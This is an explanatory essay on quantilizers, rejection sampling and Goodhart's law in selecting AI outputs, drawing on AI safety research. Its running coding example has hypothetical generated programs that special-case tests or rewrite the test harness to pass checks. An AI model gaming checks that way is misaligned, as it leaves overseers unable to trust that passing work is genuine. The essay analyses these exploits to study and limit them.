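*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking at random from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe even though nobody has inspected it, whereas choosing as hard as possible might mean choosing only among bad apples. The essay then asks where "trusted" distributions come from.

Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, considers the most natural answer, which is to train a model on human behavior. One could tell a language model trained on human writing that it is a good person who wants to accomplish some task, and let it describe what it would do. Jermyn thinks this is quite doable but doubts that it is safe, because the model might write as somebody who merely believes they are good, which would fit the prompt just as well.

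His main objection is that quantilizing adds danger about as fast as it adds power. A single sample is roughly as capable as a random good person. Such a person is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because both are rare under the base distribution. Drawing many samples and keeping the best one (strictly speaking, best-of-N) makes rare outputs more common. The model might write as an outstanding biologist having the best insight of their life, or as a deceptive AI pretending to be that biologist, and the score may not distinguish the two.

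Quantilization also takes a lot of computing power. To get one output from the top thousandth, a system has to draw about 1,000 samples on average, for a gain of ten bits of selection. Jermyn suspects that the computing power would be better used on a bigger model trained for longer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) does not expect limits on the amount of optimization in general to be an efficient safety measure, because they restrict all of an agent's planning and not just the harmful part. *Quantilization*, an overview page last edited in 2024, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

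One commenter on Jermyn's post replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that are not generative models, not to make generative models safer, and that they are meant for cases where the training distribution really is safe and the task needs little filtering. This seems right as a defense of the theorem, which shows only that a rule is not much worse than its own base distribution. The commenter considered the loss of safety from filtering fairly unimportant compared with the risk that the training distribution was unsafe to begin with. Training a second model on the filtered outputs might avoid the extra computation.

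MIRI also mentions targeted impact, an approach Taylor proposed. The designer requires the quantilizer to have a low impact in a restricted domain, but not overall, and hopes to get more of the benefits of maximization without a proportional increase in harm. Jermyn could not see how this differed from ordinary quantilization, since it seemed to lead to the same algorithm, and asked readers to explain.

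A prompt can itself be a strong form of selection. *RyanCarey's Shortform* (RyanCarey, 2021) treats a prompted language model as a quantilizer whose base distribution is human writing and whose q is the probability that a human would have written the prompt. That probability is tiny for most prompts. If one text in a billion begins with a given request, the outputs that follow it can be up to a billion times as common as they are in human writing overall, and the bound on expected harm is a billion times the average harm of human writing. A designer can avoid this by taking the prompted model as the base distribution, but then evidence that human writing is mostly harmless is no longer enough to show that k is small, and someone has to measure the prompted model.

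The theorem requires the base distribution's average hidden cost to be finite, but it doesn't require an upper limit on hidden cost. Another commenter argued that the guarantee disappears without such a limit, and Jermyn agreed, doubting that useful limits exist. However, making the harness code a thousand times rarer and its hidden cost a thousand times higher, as before, leaves the bound for a 0.1-quantilizer at 1.9. To calculate the bound, though, a designer needs to know the base average, and here the commenter's worry does apply. After 3,000 harmless draws, an engineer can be about 95% confident that harmful outputs make up less than one draw in a thousand. But if the worst of them could have a hidden cost of a million, the average could still be close to 1,000, and a 0.1-quantilizer's could be close to 10,000.

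## When sampling until a pass is the same as quantilization

A quantilizer limits expected harm because no output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. First-accepted sampling has the same kind of limit, with the pass rate p in place of q. If one draw in ten passes the check, no output becomes more than ten times as likely. When the check is a score threshold, the procedure is a quantilizer whose q is the pass rate rather than a value someone chose.

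### The probability of each accepted output

Take an output a that passes the check and has a base probability of B(a). The system returns a on the first attempt with probability B(a). To return it on the second attempt, the system must first draw a failure, which has probability 1 − p, and then draw a. To return it on attempt n, the system must first draw n − 1 failures, so the probability is (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹B(a). Adding up all the attempts gives

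B(a) × [1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …] = B(a)/p.

The series in brackets sums to 1/p when p is above zero. If p is zero, the system never stops. An output that fails the check has probability zero.

In the coding example with a threshold of 90, where p is 0.4, the first attempt returns the code that alters the test harness with probability 0.001, the second with probability 0.0006 and the third with probability 0.00036. The probabilities for all possible attempts add up to the same 0.25% as before.

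Accepting the first output that passes gives the base distribution conditioned on passing. Collecting a huge number of draws, deleting the failures and picking one of the rest at random would give the same distribution. Hoover (2022), in *The rejection sampling algorithm, and how guess-and-check is a special case*, calls this procedure guess-and-check and points out that it requires only the ability to draw outputs and check them. General rejection sampling also requires a way to calculate the target probability of each output, at least up to a constant factor. Guess-and-check therefore works with a commercial model whose probabilities aren't available.

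Conditioning leaves the relative odds of any two passing outputs unchanged. The polished solution is 90 times as likely as the harness code in the base distribution, and it remains so under any check that both pass. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, regard this as a reason to prefer the conditioned distribution to other ways of enforcing a constraint. If a model assigns 100 times as much probability to a sentence saying potatoes were first cultivated in South America as to one saying Africa, a check that accepts both sentences preserves that ratio.

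The number of attempts is also independent of which output the system returns. The probability of stopping on attempt n with output a is

(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹p × B(a)/p,

where the first factor depends only on n and the second only on a. With a threshold of 90, an engineer who waits through 20 failures has the same 0.25% chance of getting the harness code as one whose first draw passes. A long wait is still informative to someone who doesn't know the pass rate, because it suggests that p is low and the multiplier is high.

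### The bound and the share of harm that passes

Every passing output has a density ratio of 1/p, and every failing output has a ratio of 0. The proof for quantilizers therefore carries over. Multiplying each probability by the output's hidden cost and adding up gives

expected hidden cost after selection ≤ (1/p) × expected hidden cost of the base distribution.

No rule that always returns a passing output can have a smaller multiplier than first-accepted sampling. The passing outputs have a total probability of p before selection and 1 afterwards, so at least one of them must become at least 1/p times as likely. First-accepted sampling makes each of them exactly 1/p times as likely.

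Kim and colleagues prove a similar result for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the density ratio over the outputs that a rule returns. First-accepted sampling has a divergence of ln(1/p) nats from the base distribution, and every other distribution confined to the pass region has a larger one. They caution that the method can still produce undesirable outputs if the check misjudges them.

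The bound allows for the worst case, in which all the hidden cost lies in the pass region. If only a share s of the base distribution's hidden cost lies there, then

expected hidden cost after selection = (s/p) × expected hidden cost of the base distribution.

The bound is exact when s is 1. The check lowers expected harm when s, the share of the harm that comes from outputs that pass, is below p, the share of outputs that pass. The outputs that pass are then less harmful on average than the ones that fail.

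All the hidden cost in the coding example comes from the two exploits. Suppose the engineer still requires a score of at least 90 but adds a second check, which compares the test files with a clean copy and rejects any program that has altered the harness. The pass rate is then 0.399. The special-casing code can still pass, and it accounts for 0.09 of the base hidden cost of 0.19, so s is 0.47. The expected hidden cost after selection is 0.09/0.399 = 0.226, less than half of the 0.475 without the second check. It is still above the base figure because selection makes the special-casing code 2.5 times as common.

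Selection can also reduce hidden cost without catching either exploit. Suppose every broken draft also writes passwords to a log file, with a hidden cost of 1. The base cost rises to 0.6 + 0.19 = 0.79. With a threshold of 90, 24% of that cost lies in the pass region, so the expected cost after selection is (0.24/0.4) × 0.79 = 0.475, a reduction of about 40%. The upper bound was 0.79/0.4 = 1.975.

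An engineer can estimate p from the fraction of draws that pass, but estimating s requires knowing which outputs are harmful, so in practice the available guarantee is usually 1/p.

### Score thresholds of 90, 95 and 99

In the original example, both exploits pass at each of these thresholds, so s is 1 and the hidden cost equals the bound.

| Threshold | Pass rate p | Average draws | Chance of an honest, working program | Chance of the harness code | Expected hidden cost |
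|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 97.5% | 0.25% | 0.475 |
| 95 | 0.1 | 10 | 90% | 1% | 1.9 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 100 | 0% | 10% | 19 |

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) describes an imperfect check by the share of correct candidates it accepts and the share of wrong ones it accepts. If the plain and polished solutions count as correct and everything else as wrong, a threshold of 90 accepts every correct program and 1.6% of the wrong ones. Raising the threshold to 95 lowers the share of correct programs accepted to 23%, and raising it to 99 lowers it to zero. The share of wrong programs accepted stays at 1.6%, because the broken draft already fails at 90 and both exploits still pass at 99.

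Quantilizers with q = 0.4, 0.1 and 0.01 return each output with the same probability as these three checks. The outputs that reach a threshold are the top fraction p of the base distribution, and both rules sample from them in proportion to their base probabilities. Benjamin Kolb's *Scalable Soft Optimization*, a project proposal for AI Safety Camp, uses this fact to design quantilizers for reinforcement learning, in which an agent samples from the courses of action whose total reward reaches a threshold. If the threshold is the highest attainable reward, the agent is a maximizer. Lowering the threshold makes its behavior more typical of the base distribution.

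Kolb calls this a slightly restrictive version of quantilization. A threshold can't divide a group of tied outputs, so thresholds in the coding example can produce only five values of q: 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. A quantilizer with q = 0.2 has to include only part of the plain solution's probability, which no threshold can do.

### Fixing the threshold or fixing the fraction

Even when the two rules produce the same distribution, a quantilizer's designer chooses the fraction q in advance, while the designer of a fixed check chooses the passing score. The base distribution then determines the score needed to be in the quantilizer's top fraction, or the fraction of outputs that pass the check.

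Statisticians face the same choice when they test many settings for a simulation and keep those that best match real data. CEA's *Defining the percentile*, a page of documentation for statistical software, describes both options. A user can keep every setting whose output is within a chosen distance of the data, or keep a fixed fraction of the settings tested. The software keeps a fixed fraction, 1% by default, so it always keeps some settings, even if none match the data well.

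The difference matters when the same system handles tasks of varying difficulty. Suppose a harder programming task makes honest solutions a tenth as common but leaves exploits as common as before. The plain solution now has a base probability of 0.03 and the polished solution 0.009, and the broken draft has the rest. A check at 90 now passes only 4.9% of draws, so the expected hidden cost of the accepted output rises from 0.475 to 0.19/0.049 = 3.9. A quantilizer with q = 0.4 still has an expected hidden cost of 0.475, but it returns a broken draft 88% of the time.

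On an easier task, the fixed check can be safer than the quantilizer. If 90% of draws score at least 90 and exploits are as common as before, the check's hidden cost is 0.19/0.9 = 0.21. The quantilizer's remains 0.475, because it still samples from the top 40%.

### When the check reports only pass or fail

Many checks give no score beyond pass or fail. A quantilizer can still use one by giving every pass a score of 1 and every failure a score of 0, which creates two large groups of tied outputs. The earlier formula for ties then gives two cases:

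- If p is at least q, the quantilizer returns each passing output with probability B(a)/p and never returns a failure, so it is identical to first-accepted sampling.
- If p is below q, it returns each passing output with probability B(a)/q. These probabilities add up to p/q, and the rest goes to failures in proportion to their base probabilities.

The multiplier is therefore 1/p or 1/q, whichever is smaller. The rules differ only when passes are rarer than q. The quantilizer then sometimes returns a failing output, which keeps its multiplier at 1/q, while first-accepted sampling keeps drawing until an output passes.

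With a check at 99 and q = 0.1, the pass rate is 0.01, so the quantilizer returns a passing output one time in ten. The table also includes a quantilizer that has the same q but ranks outputs by their full scores.

| Output | First-accepted sampling | Quantilizer, pass/fail | Quantilizer, full score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken draft | 0% | 54.5% | 0% |
| Plain working solution | 0% | 27.3% | 0% |
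| Polished solution | 0% | 8.2% | 90% |
| Code that special-cases the tests | 90% | 9% | 9% |
| Code that alters the test harness | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Expected hidden cost | 19 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Expected score | 99.1 | 64.0 | 95.4 |

Both quantilizers have a tenth of the hidden harm of first-accepted sampling. The one that uses the full score is far more useful, because it can fill the remaining 90% with the polished solution. The pass/fail quantilizer doesn't distinguish a polished solution from a broken draft, since both fail at 99.

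Rerunning the pass/fail quantilizer until it returns a pass is first-accepted sampling in two stages, with the same expected hidden cost of 19. The quantilizer's protection depends on the engineer accepting a failure, or no answer, nine times in ten.

### Checks that accept at random

Some tests are flaky, meaning that the same program can pass on one run and fail on the next, perhaps because a server responds slowly. To include such tests, let r(a) be the probability that the check accepts output a when the model produces it. The pass rate is the average of these probabilities:

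p = Σ B(a)r(a).

Each attempt returns a with probability B(a)r(a) and leads to another attempt with probability 1 − p. Summing over attempts as before, the probability of eventually returning a is B(a)r(a)/p. The density ratio is r(a)/p, which is at most 1/p because r(a) is at most 1, so the bound still holds. The s/p formula also holds if s is the average acceptance probability weighted by hidden cost, Σ B(a)r(a)c(a)/Σ B(a)c(a).

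*Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) uses Bayes' rule to derive the same distribution for a system that marks text as machine-written. The system always accepts some candidates and accepts the others with probability e^(−ε), for a small ε. The pass rate is therefore between e^(−ε) and 1, so every density ratio is between e^(−ε) and e^ε. With ε = 0.1, no text becomes more than about 11% more likely or 10% less likely. More generally, if a check accepts every output with probability at least r, its multiplier is at most 1/r.

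Flaky tests can make selection more harmful even though the bound holds. Suppose the plain solution, the polished solution and the special-casing code each reach a score of 90 on only 80% of runs. The harness code rewrites the results, so it reaches 90 every time. The pass rate falls from 0.4 to 0.32, and the expected hidden cost rises from 0.475 to 0.54.

Requiring repeated passes makes this worse. If a program must pass ten runs in a row, and its runs are independent, programs that depend on the real tests succeed only 0.8¹⁰ = 11% of the time, while the harness code always succeeds. The harness code then makes up 2.3% of accepted outputs, and the expected hidden cost is 2.5. If the engineer reruns failures and accepts a program that passes any of three runs, the expected hidden cost is 0.477, nearly the same as with reliable tests. Requiring repeated passes is better when the harmful programs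 are the ones that pass by luck, such as a program that corrupts data only occasionally.

These calculations treat runs as independent only once the program is known. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* notes that repeated checks of the same candidate are not independent in general, because candidates differ in how likely they are to pass. In the flaky example, a newly drawn program passes 32% of the time, but a program that has passed once passes its next run 80% of the time. Ten passes by one program are therefore much weaker evidence about the model than one pass by each of ten separately drawn programs.

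Accepting outputs at random can also produce distributions that no fixed threshold can. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard method. If the ratio of the target distribution's density to the base distribution's is never more than M, the system accepts each output with probability equal to its ratio divided by M. The pass rate is then 1/M, so any selection rule with a finite M can be implemented by accepting the first output that passes a suitable random check. Xiong and colleagues warn that the pass rate can be very low when the target distribution is far from the base distribution.

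The method fills in the missing values of q in the coding example. For q = 0.2, the system accepts the polished solution and both exploits every time, accepts the plain solution one time in three, and never accepts the broken draft. The pass rate is 0.1 + 0.3/3 = 0.2, and the result is exactly the 0.2-quantilizer. For the pass/fail quantilizer with a check at 99 and q = 0.1, the system accepts every pass and one failure in eleven.

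A check can also accept higher-scoring outputs more often. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) covers the general case, which weights each output by some function g. If the check accepts each output with probability proportional to g, the system returns it with probability proportional to its base probability times g.

Kolb proposes an S-shaped acceptance curve because a sharp threshold assigns some outputs a probability of zero, which can cause problems for training algorithms. The formula is

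r(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−(score − threshold)/α)),

where a smaller α makes the curve steeper and brings the rule closer to a quantilizer. With a threshold of 90 and α = 2, the check accepts half of the plain solutions and more than 99% of the harness programs, and the expected hidden cost is 0.77.

The threshold's position matters as well as the curve's steepness. With the threshold at 90, the curve is nearly flat among the highest scores, so the check hardly distinguishes a 99 from a 100. In the coding example, it is about twice as likely to accept the harness code as the plain solution. Kolb notes that as the threshold rises without limit, the curve approaches an exponential, the form that reinforcement learning methods of this kind commonly use. In that limit, the check is 148 times as likely to accept the harness code as the plain solution, and the expected hidden cost rises to 9.7.

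### What the derivation assumes

The bound requires independent draws, a fixed base distribution, a fixed check, and a hidden cost that is never negative. Independence justifies multiplying the probabilities of successive failures. The draws are no longer independent if, for example, the model reads its failed attempts before trying again.

Changing the prompt changes the base distribution. Suppose the check requires a score of 99, and an engineer adds "make sure every test passes" to the prompt, which makes both exploits ten times as common. The pass rate rises from 0.01 to 0.1, so the multiplier falls from 100 to 10. But the expected hidden cost under the base distribution rises tenfold, to 1.9, so for accepted outputs it is still 19. A higher pass rate is evidence of less harm only if the base distribution hasn't become more harmful.

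Kim and colleagues change the base distribution deliberately to save computing time. Their method, GUARD, trains a model to satisfy a constraint more often and then samples from that model until an output passes. They prove that the distance from the ideal distribution (the original model conditioned on passing) to the trained model has two parts:

KL(ideal, trained model) = KL(ideal, GUARD's outputs) + ln(1/pass rate).

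If the trained model is close to the ideal distribution, both parts are small, so GUARD is fast and changes the odds among passing outputs very little. A high pass rate alone guarantees only that GUARD is fast, because a model that almost always writes the same passing program has a pass rate near 1 but may be far from the ideal distribution.

The pass rate must also be the rate for the specific task. If p is 0.5 on one task and 0.005 on another, using their average gives a multiplier of about 4, but the multiplier on the second task is 200.

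The bound still holds if the check changes on a schedule set in advance. Suppose the system requires a score of 99 for its first ten attempts and 90 from then on. It finds a pass in the first ten attempts 9.6% of the time, and the expected hidden cost is then 19. Otherwise the expected cost is 0.475, so the overall expected cost is 2.2. For any such schedule, the multiplier is at most 1 divided by the lowest pass rate on the schedule, because the result is a mixture of distributions that each satisfy their own bound.

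The check must also judge complete outputs. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) shows that checking text piece by piece can change the relative odds of the sequences that pass. Suppose a model picks one of two approaches to a program with equal probability. The first produces an honest program that passes 90% of the time, and the second produces a passing exploit 10% of the time. If the system redraws the whole program after each failure, it returns the exploit 10% of the time. If it keeps the approach and redraws only the rest, it returns the exploit 50% of the time, which is ten times the exploit's base probability of 5%. Redrawing whole programs can at most double the probability of any program, because half of all complete programs pass.

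To avoid this, a model that writes piece by piece would have to predict which beginnings are likely to lead to a pass. Kim and colleagues prove that no efficient model can do this exactly in every case, assuming the widely held conjecture that P ≠ NP. For example, a model might write a hard puzzle followed by a proposed solution, with a check that accepts only correct solutions. An efficient second model that reproduced the accepted outputs exactly would begin with a puzzle only if the puzzle had a solution, so its probabilities would quickly reveal which puzzles are solvable, contradicting the conjecture. Drawing complete outputs until one passes avoids the problem but can take a very long time when passes are rare.

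The fourth condition, that hidden cost is never negative, matters because hidden benefits can offset harms in the base average. In the earlier example of Carey's setting, the base average is 0.19, but every output in the top tenth has a hidden cost of 100. A check at 95 would always return one of those outputs, so the expected cost would be 100, above the 1/p bound of 1.9.

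## How strict checks and narrow pass regions weaken the bound

The 1/p bound on expected hidden cost is useful when half of all draws pass, but of little use when only one in a million does. Passes can be rare because the engineer set a high threshold on a graded score, or because the task is so hard that few outputs pass. The multiplier 1/p can be the same in both cases, even though the system returns very different outputs.

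### Raising the threshold on a score

As the threshold rises, the pass region shrinks to the highest-scoring outputs. In the coding example, only the harness code passes a threshold of 100. The system therefore chooses the same output a maximizer would, with a hidden cost of 100, after an average of 1,000 draws.

The limit is the best-scoring output the model can produce, which may not be the best-scoring one that exists. If the base distribution gave the harness code a probability of zero, a check at 100 would run forever. The strictest check that could finish would be 99, and it would return the special-casing code, with a hidden cost of 10. A maximizer that searched all possible programs could still find the harness code.

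If some honest programs also scored 100, with a total base probability of 0.009, a check at 100 would return the harness code 10% of the time instead of always.

Many scores have no natural maximum. If scores follow a normal distribution, the multiplier grows quickly with the threshold, measured in standard deviations above the mean.

| Threshold | Pass rate | Multiplier | Average accepted score |
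|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 44 | 2.37 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 741 | 3.28 |
| 4 | 0.0032% | 31,600 | 4.23 |

Raising the threshold from 2 to 3 increases the multiplier 17-fold, and raising it from 3 to 4 increases the multiplier another 43-fold. Each step adds only about 0.9 to the average accepted score. A strict check on such a score returns outputs that barely pass, because scores far above the threshold are much rarer than scores just above it. A maximizer instead picks the most extreme output available.

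### A narrow pass region with no ranking inside it

A pass/fail check can have a tiny pass rate without favoring extreme outputs. Suppose a programming puzzle has three kinds of passing output. A textbook method has a base probability of 0.0008, an unusual trick 0.00015, and code that alters the harness 0.00005. These add up to a pass rate of 0.001, so the multiplier is 1,000, the same as for the threshold of 100.

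Here, though, the system returns the textbook method 80% of the time, the trick 15% and the harness code 5%. If the harness code again has a hidden cost of 100 and the others have none, the expected hidden cost is 5 instead of 100. The check makes every passing output 1,000 times as likely, so the textbook method is still the most common way to pass.

This helps only if the most common way to pass is an honest one. On a hard task it may not be.

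### Honest success against exploits

Suppose an exploit has a base probability of 0.001 and a hidden cost of 100, and honest successes are harmless. If a single draw succeeds honestly with probability h, the exploit's share of accepted outputs is

0.001/(h + 0.001).

The next table holds the exploit's probability fixed and makes the task harder.

| Chance of honest success per draw | Average draws | Exploit's share of accepted outputs | Expected hidden cost |
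|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.2% | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 91 | 9% | 9.1 |
| 0.0001 | 909 | 91% | 91 |

The base distribution's expected hidden cost is 0.1 in every row. On harder tasks, the model cheats at the same rate but succeeds honestly less often, so a larger share of the passes are exploits. Honest passes and exploits are equally common when h is 0.001.

A single draw on the hardest task is still nearly harmless, because it fails 99.89% of the time. The harm comes from rejecting those failures and drawing again until something passes. If a task is impossible, perhaps because a bug in one of its tests makes every honest program fail, the system returns the exploit every time. The exploit's multiplier is then 1,000, and it can't go higher because the exploit keeps the pass rate at 0.001.

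Improving the check can raise the multiplier while reducing harm. If the engineer adds a test that catches nine in ten exploits on the hardest task, the pass rate falls from 0.0011 to 0.0002, so the multiplier rises from 909 to 5,000. But exploits' share of passing outputs falls from 91% to 50%, and the expected hidden cost falls from 91 to 50. An engineer choosing between two checks for the same task therefore shouldn't prefer one just because more outputs pass it.

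### When a score is value plus error

The exploit calculation divides passing outputs into two kinds, whereas Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, let quality and error vary continuously. In their model, an output's score is its true value V plus an error X, and selection keeps outputs whose score reaches a threshold t. They note that this could model a satisficing agent that takes random acceptable actions, as first-accepted sampling does. They then examine how the average value of the accepted outputs changes as t rises.

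If value and error are independent, the answer depends on how often extreme errors occur. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, as it does for financial returns. Otherwise it is light-tailed, as when it follows a bell curve.

Suppose one program in ten has a value of 10 and the rest have a value of 0, so the average is 1. The heavy-tailed error in the table is at least x with probability 1/x², for any x above 1. The light-tailed error follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 5.

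| Threshold | Average accepted value, heavy-tailed error | Average accepted value, light-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8.0 | 8.2 |
| 20 | 3.1 | 9.9 |
| 30 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 10.0 |

At a threshold of 100, a good program passes if its error is at least 90, and a worthless one passes if its error is at least 100. With the heavy-tailed error, the good program is only 1.23 times as likely to pass, so being good hardly helps. With the bell curve and a threshold of 30, a good program passes if its error is at least 20, and a worthless one passes if its error is at least 30. The good program is then about 32,000 times as likely to pass, so almost every program that passes is good.

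The heavy-tailed case is also harder to notice because the system still finishes. At a threshold of 100, selection has lost nearly all its benefit, but about one draw in 9,800 passes. With the bell curve, so few draws would reach 100 that the system would never finish.

Kwa and colleagues prove general versions of both results. For the heavy-tailed result, V must have a finite average, and extreme values of V must be sufficiently rarer than extreme errors. The error must also be "subexponential", a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed, which means that a very large sum of two independent errors almost always comes from one huge error rather than two fairly large ones. The average accepted value then returns to the average of the base distribution as t rises.

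The proof divides outputs by their value. Outputs of ordinary value pass only if their error is enormous, and the chance of such an error is nearly the same for all of them, so selection barely changes their relative frequencies. Outputs of extreme value are too rare to affect the average, and so are those that combine a fairly high value with a fairly large error.

The light-tailed result requires the ratio of the chance that the error exceeds t + 1 to the chance that it exceeds t to approach zero as t grows. If V also has a finite average but no upper limit, the average accepted value grows without limit as the check gets stricter.

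In the heavy-tailed case, value falls back to the base average but not below it. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a technical post with the same heavy-tail result, proves that no threshold can do worse than the average when value and error are independent. Among outputs with a given error x, the check accepts those with a value of at least t − x, and removing the lowest values from a group can't lower its average. Since this holds for every x, it holds overall.

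One reader objected that returning to the starting point is hardly "catastrophic". The reply was that the name refers to "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network completely loses a skill it had learned. An alignment method that leaves a model no better than before has also failed, and the starting point may be dangerous if the model is very capable.

Heavy tails can also weaken another common safeguard, a limit on the KL divergence from the base distribution. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the score is heavy-tailed, a model can have an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. In the example with the 1/x² error, suppose training raised the chance of an error above 10,000 from one in 100 million to one in 1,000. The average error would rise from 2 to about 22 and the largest density ratio would be 100,000, but the KL divergence would be only about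 0.01 nats.

First-accepted sampling with the same KL divergence would have a pass rate of 99% and a multiplier of 1.01. A small KL divergence therefore implies a small multiplier for first-accepted sampling, but a model trained in some other way can have a small KL divergence and a large multiplier. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they measured appeared light-tailed, but they expect that some future sources of reward may not be.

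### When error and value depend on each other

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence seems not to hold in practice. It fails in the coding example, where the harness code has both the largest error and the lowest true value, so a threshold of 100 lowers the average true value to far below the base average.

Even if a score is right on average at every level of value, a check based on it can select the worst outputs. Suppose 99% of outputs have a value of 0 and the score measures them exactly. The other 1% have a value of −100, and the score's error on them is equally likely to be +200 or −200. A check that requires a score of at least 100 accepts only outputs from the harmful 1%, because −100 + 200 = 100. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* constructs a similar continuous example.

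Making a score more accurate can also make the accepted outputs worse. Kwa and colleagues first assume that value and error are independent and normally distributed, so stricter selection raises the average value without limit. They then remove the error from every output whose value is more than one standard deviation from the mean. Those outputs can no longer score above their true value, so almost all the highest scores belong to ordinary outputs with large positive errors. As selection gets stricter, the average accepted value approaches 1, the top of the ordinary range, because the better ordinary outputs need slightly less error to pass. Kwa and colleagues give this limit as 0, but their main point holds, since the average no longer grows without limit.

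Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart’s law*, work out two dependent cases in detail. In the first, value and error follow a joint bell curve. Let a be the variance of the value, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, which is negative when better outputs tend to have lower errors. For a high threshold m, measured from the average score, the average accepted value is approximately

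m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

With a = 2 and b = 1, this is about 0.67m if c is 0, 0.63m if c is 0.5, and 0.75m if c is −0.5. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case "benign". The correlation between score and value among accepted outputs falls toward zero, but the average value keeps rising.

The result assumes that a is larger than b. This makes a + c positive, because the size of a covariance can't exceed the square root of ab, which is then less than a. If the error varies more than the value, a + c can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the formula gives −0.25m, so a stricter check makes the accepted outputs steadily worse, even though neither tail is heavy.

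In the second case, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest for the worst outputs. The value has an average of 1 and a minimum of 0, and strict selection drives it to the minimum. With one choice of parameters, about one output in 400 passes a threshold of 20, and the outputs that pass have an average value of about 0.0025. The value falls faster in the limit when the error's tail is less heavy, because a large error is then a sign of an even worse output.

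The 1/p bound on hidden cost does not depend on the shape of the tails or on independence. In the example where 1% of outputs are harmful, counting each loss of 100 as hidden cost gives a base cost of 1. Half of those outputs pass and no others do, so p is 0.005 and the bound is 200, while the actual cost is 100. The bound holds, but it offers little protection when the pass rate is this low.

### Whether conditional sampling amounts to a search for the maximum

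Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) introduced the Decision Transformer, which chooses actions the way a language model chooses words. It learns from records of past behavior that include the total reward still to come, and the user then asks for actions that go with a high reward. Its design raised the question of whether sampling from outputs known to score well is effectively the same as searching for the highest score. AI safety researchers have argued about this online.

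People who see a real difference often point to image generators. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* gives the example of adjusting an image to maximize a classifier's "cat" score, which produces a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur. A generative model given the caption "cat" produces a normal-looking cat, because it samples from images that resemble its training data.

Another example is a 600-token essay praising a company (a token is a word or part of a word). Sampling five essays from a language model and keeping the most positive one would probably give a reasonable essay. Searching every possible text for the best combination of positivity and probability might instead return the word "good" 600 times.

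Even a perfect model of language could assign a repetitive text a higher probability than any particular natural essay, because so many natural essays share the probability. If 10²⁰⁰ natural essays share nearly all of it equally, each has a probability of about 10⁻²⁰⁰. The repetitive text could have a probability of only 10⁻⁵⁰ and still be the most probable text. A search for the most probable text would find it, but a sampler would almost never produce it.

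On the other side, one argument is that conditional sampling is itself the solution to a maximization problem. Among all distributions, the one with the highest average utility minus KL divergence from the base gives each output a probability proportional to

base probability × e^utility.

Conditioning on a pass fits this pattern if all passes have the same utility and all failures have utility minus infinity. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' proof that the conditioned distribution is the closest to the base distribution among those that always pass.

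The reply is that this maximizes over distributions, while argmax search maximizes over single outputs. KL divergence depends on the whole distribution, so it can't be replaced by a separate penalty on each output. In the essay example, the best distribution could spread its probability over a vast number of positive essays, while a search for the best single text would have to pick one. This reply seems correct, and two of the people who disagreed ended up accepting the same statement about distributions.

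The case for equating selection by a check with optimization is stronger when passes are extremely rare. Suppose random button presses have less than one chance in a googol (10¹⁰⁰) of getting past the first boss in a video game. Any sequence sampled on the condition that it gets past the boss must look like the work of a powerful optimizer.

But a million random games would almost certainly not include one in which the boss is defeated. If a user asked a model trained on those games for a high score, its response would depend on how it generalized to a part of the game missing from its training data. The person who gave this example concluded that hard optimization by conditional sampling works in theory but not in practice.

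First-accepted sampling avoids the generalization problem because it draws outputs from the model until one passes. In the video game, this would take practically forever. A Decision Transformer responds immediately, but it only approximates the conditioned distribution, so the 1/p bound may not apply to it.

How a user asks for high reward also matters. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* likens asking for a fixed reward to satisficing, and asking for a high percentile of past rewards to quantilization. It describes weighting each output's probability by e^reward as much closer to optimizing and less likely to be safe, because an output with a very high reward can become likely no matter how rare it was before.

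With a threshold at the highest attainable score, conditional sampling and argmax search return the same output, apart from ties. With a lower threshold they differ, because conditional sampling preserves the relative odds of the outputs that pass. For example, if an exploit has a base probability of one in a billion and one draw in 10,000 passes the check, conditional sampling returns the exploit with a probability of at most one in 100,000. This holds even if the exploit has the highest score, in which case argmax search would return it every time.

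One participant in these discussions suggested measuring selection in bits, where a pass rate of one in 2ⁿ counts as n bits, and staying slightly below the number needed to reach an exploit. First-accepted sampling needs a larger margin. If an exploit takes n bits to reach, it can still make up half of the accepted outputs at n − 1 bits. Keeping it below 1% takes a margin of about seven bits.

### Estimating the pass rate

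If draws are independent and each passes with probability p, the average number of draws up to and including the first pass is 1/p, which is also the multiplier in the bound. An engineer can therefore estimate the multiplier by running the procedure many times on the same task. Estimating it to within about 10% takes roughly 100 runs. A single run gives a poor estimate because the number of draws varies so much. With a pass rate of 0.001, the average is 1,000 draws, but about one run in ten finishes within 105.

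A pass rate pooled over many tasks can greatly understate even the average multiplier. Suppose half the tasks have a pass rate of 0.5 and the other half 0.001. The pooled rate is about 0.25, which suggests a multiplier of 4, but the average multiplier is (2 + 1,000)/2 = 501.

The engineer can get the right average by continuing on every task until an output passes and then dividing the total number of attempts by the number of tasks. But this average doesn't show the difference between the two groups, so it's better to record attempts separately for each task.

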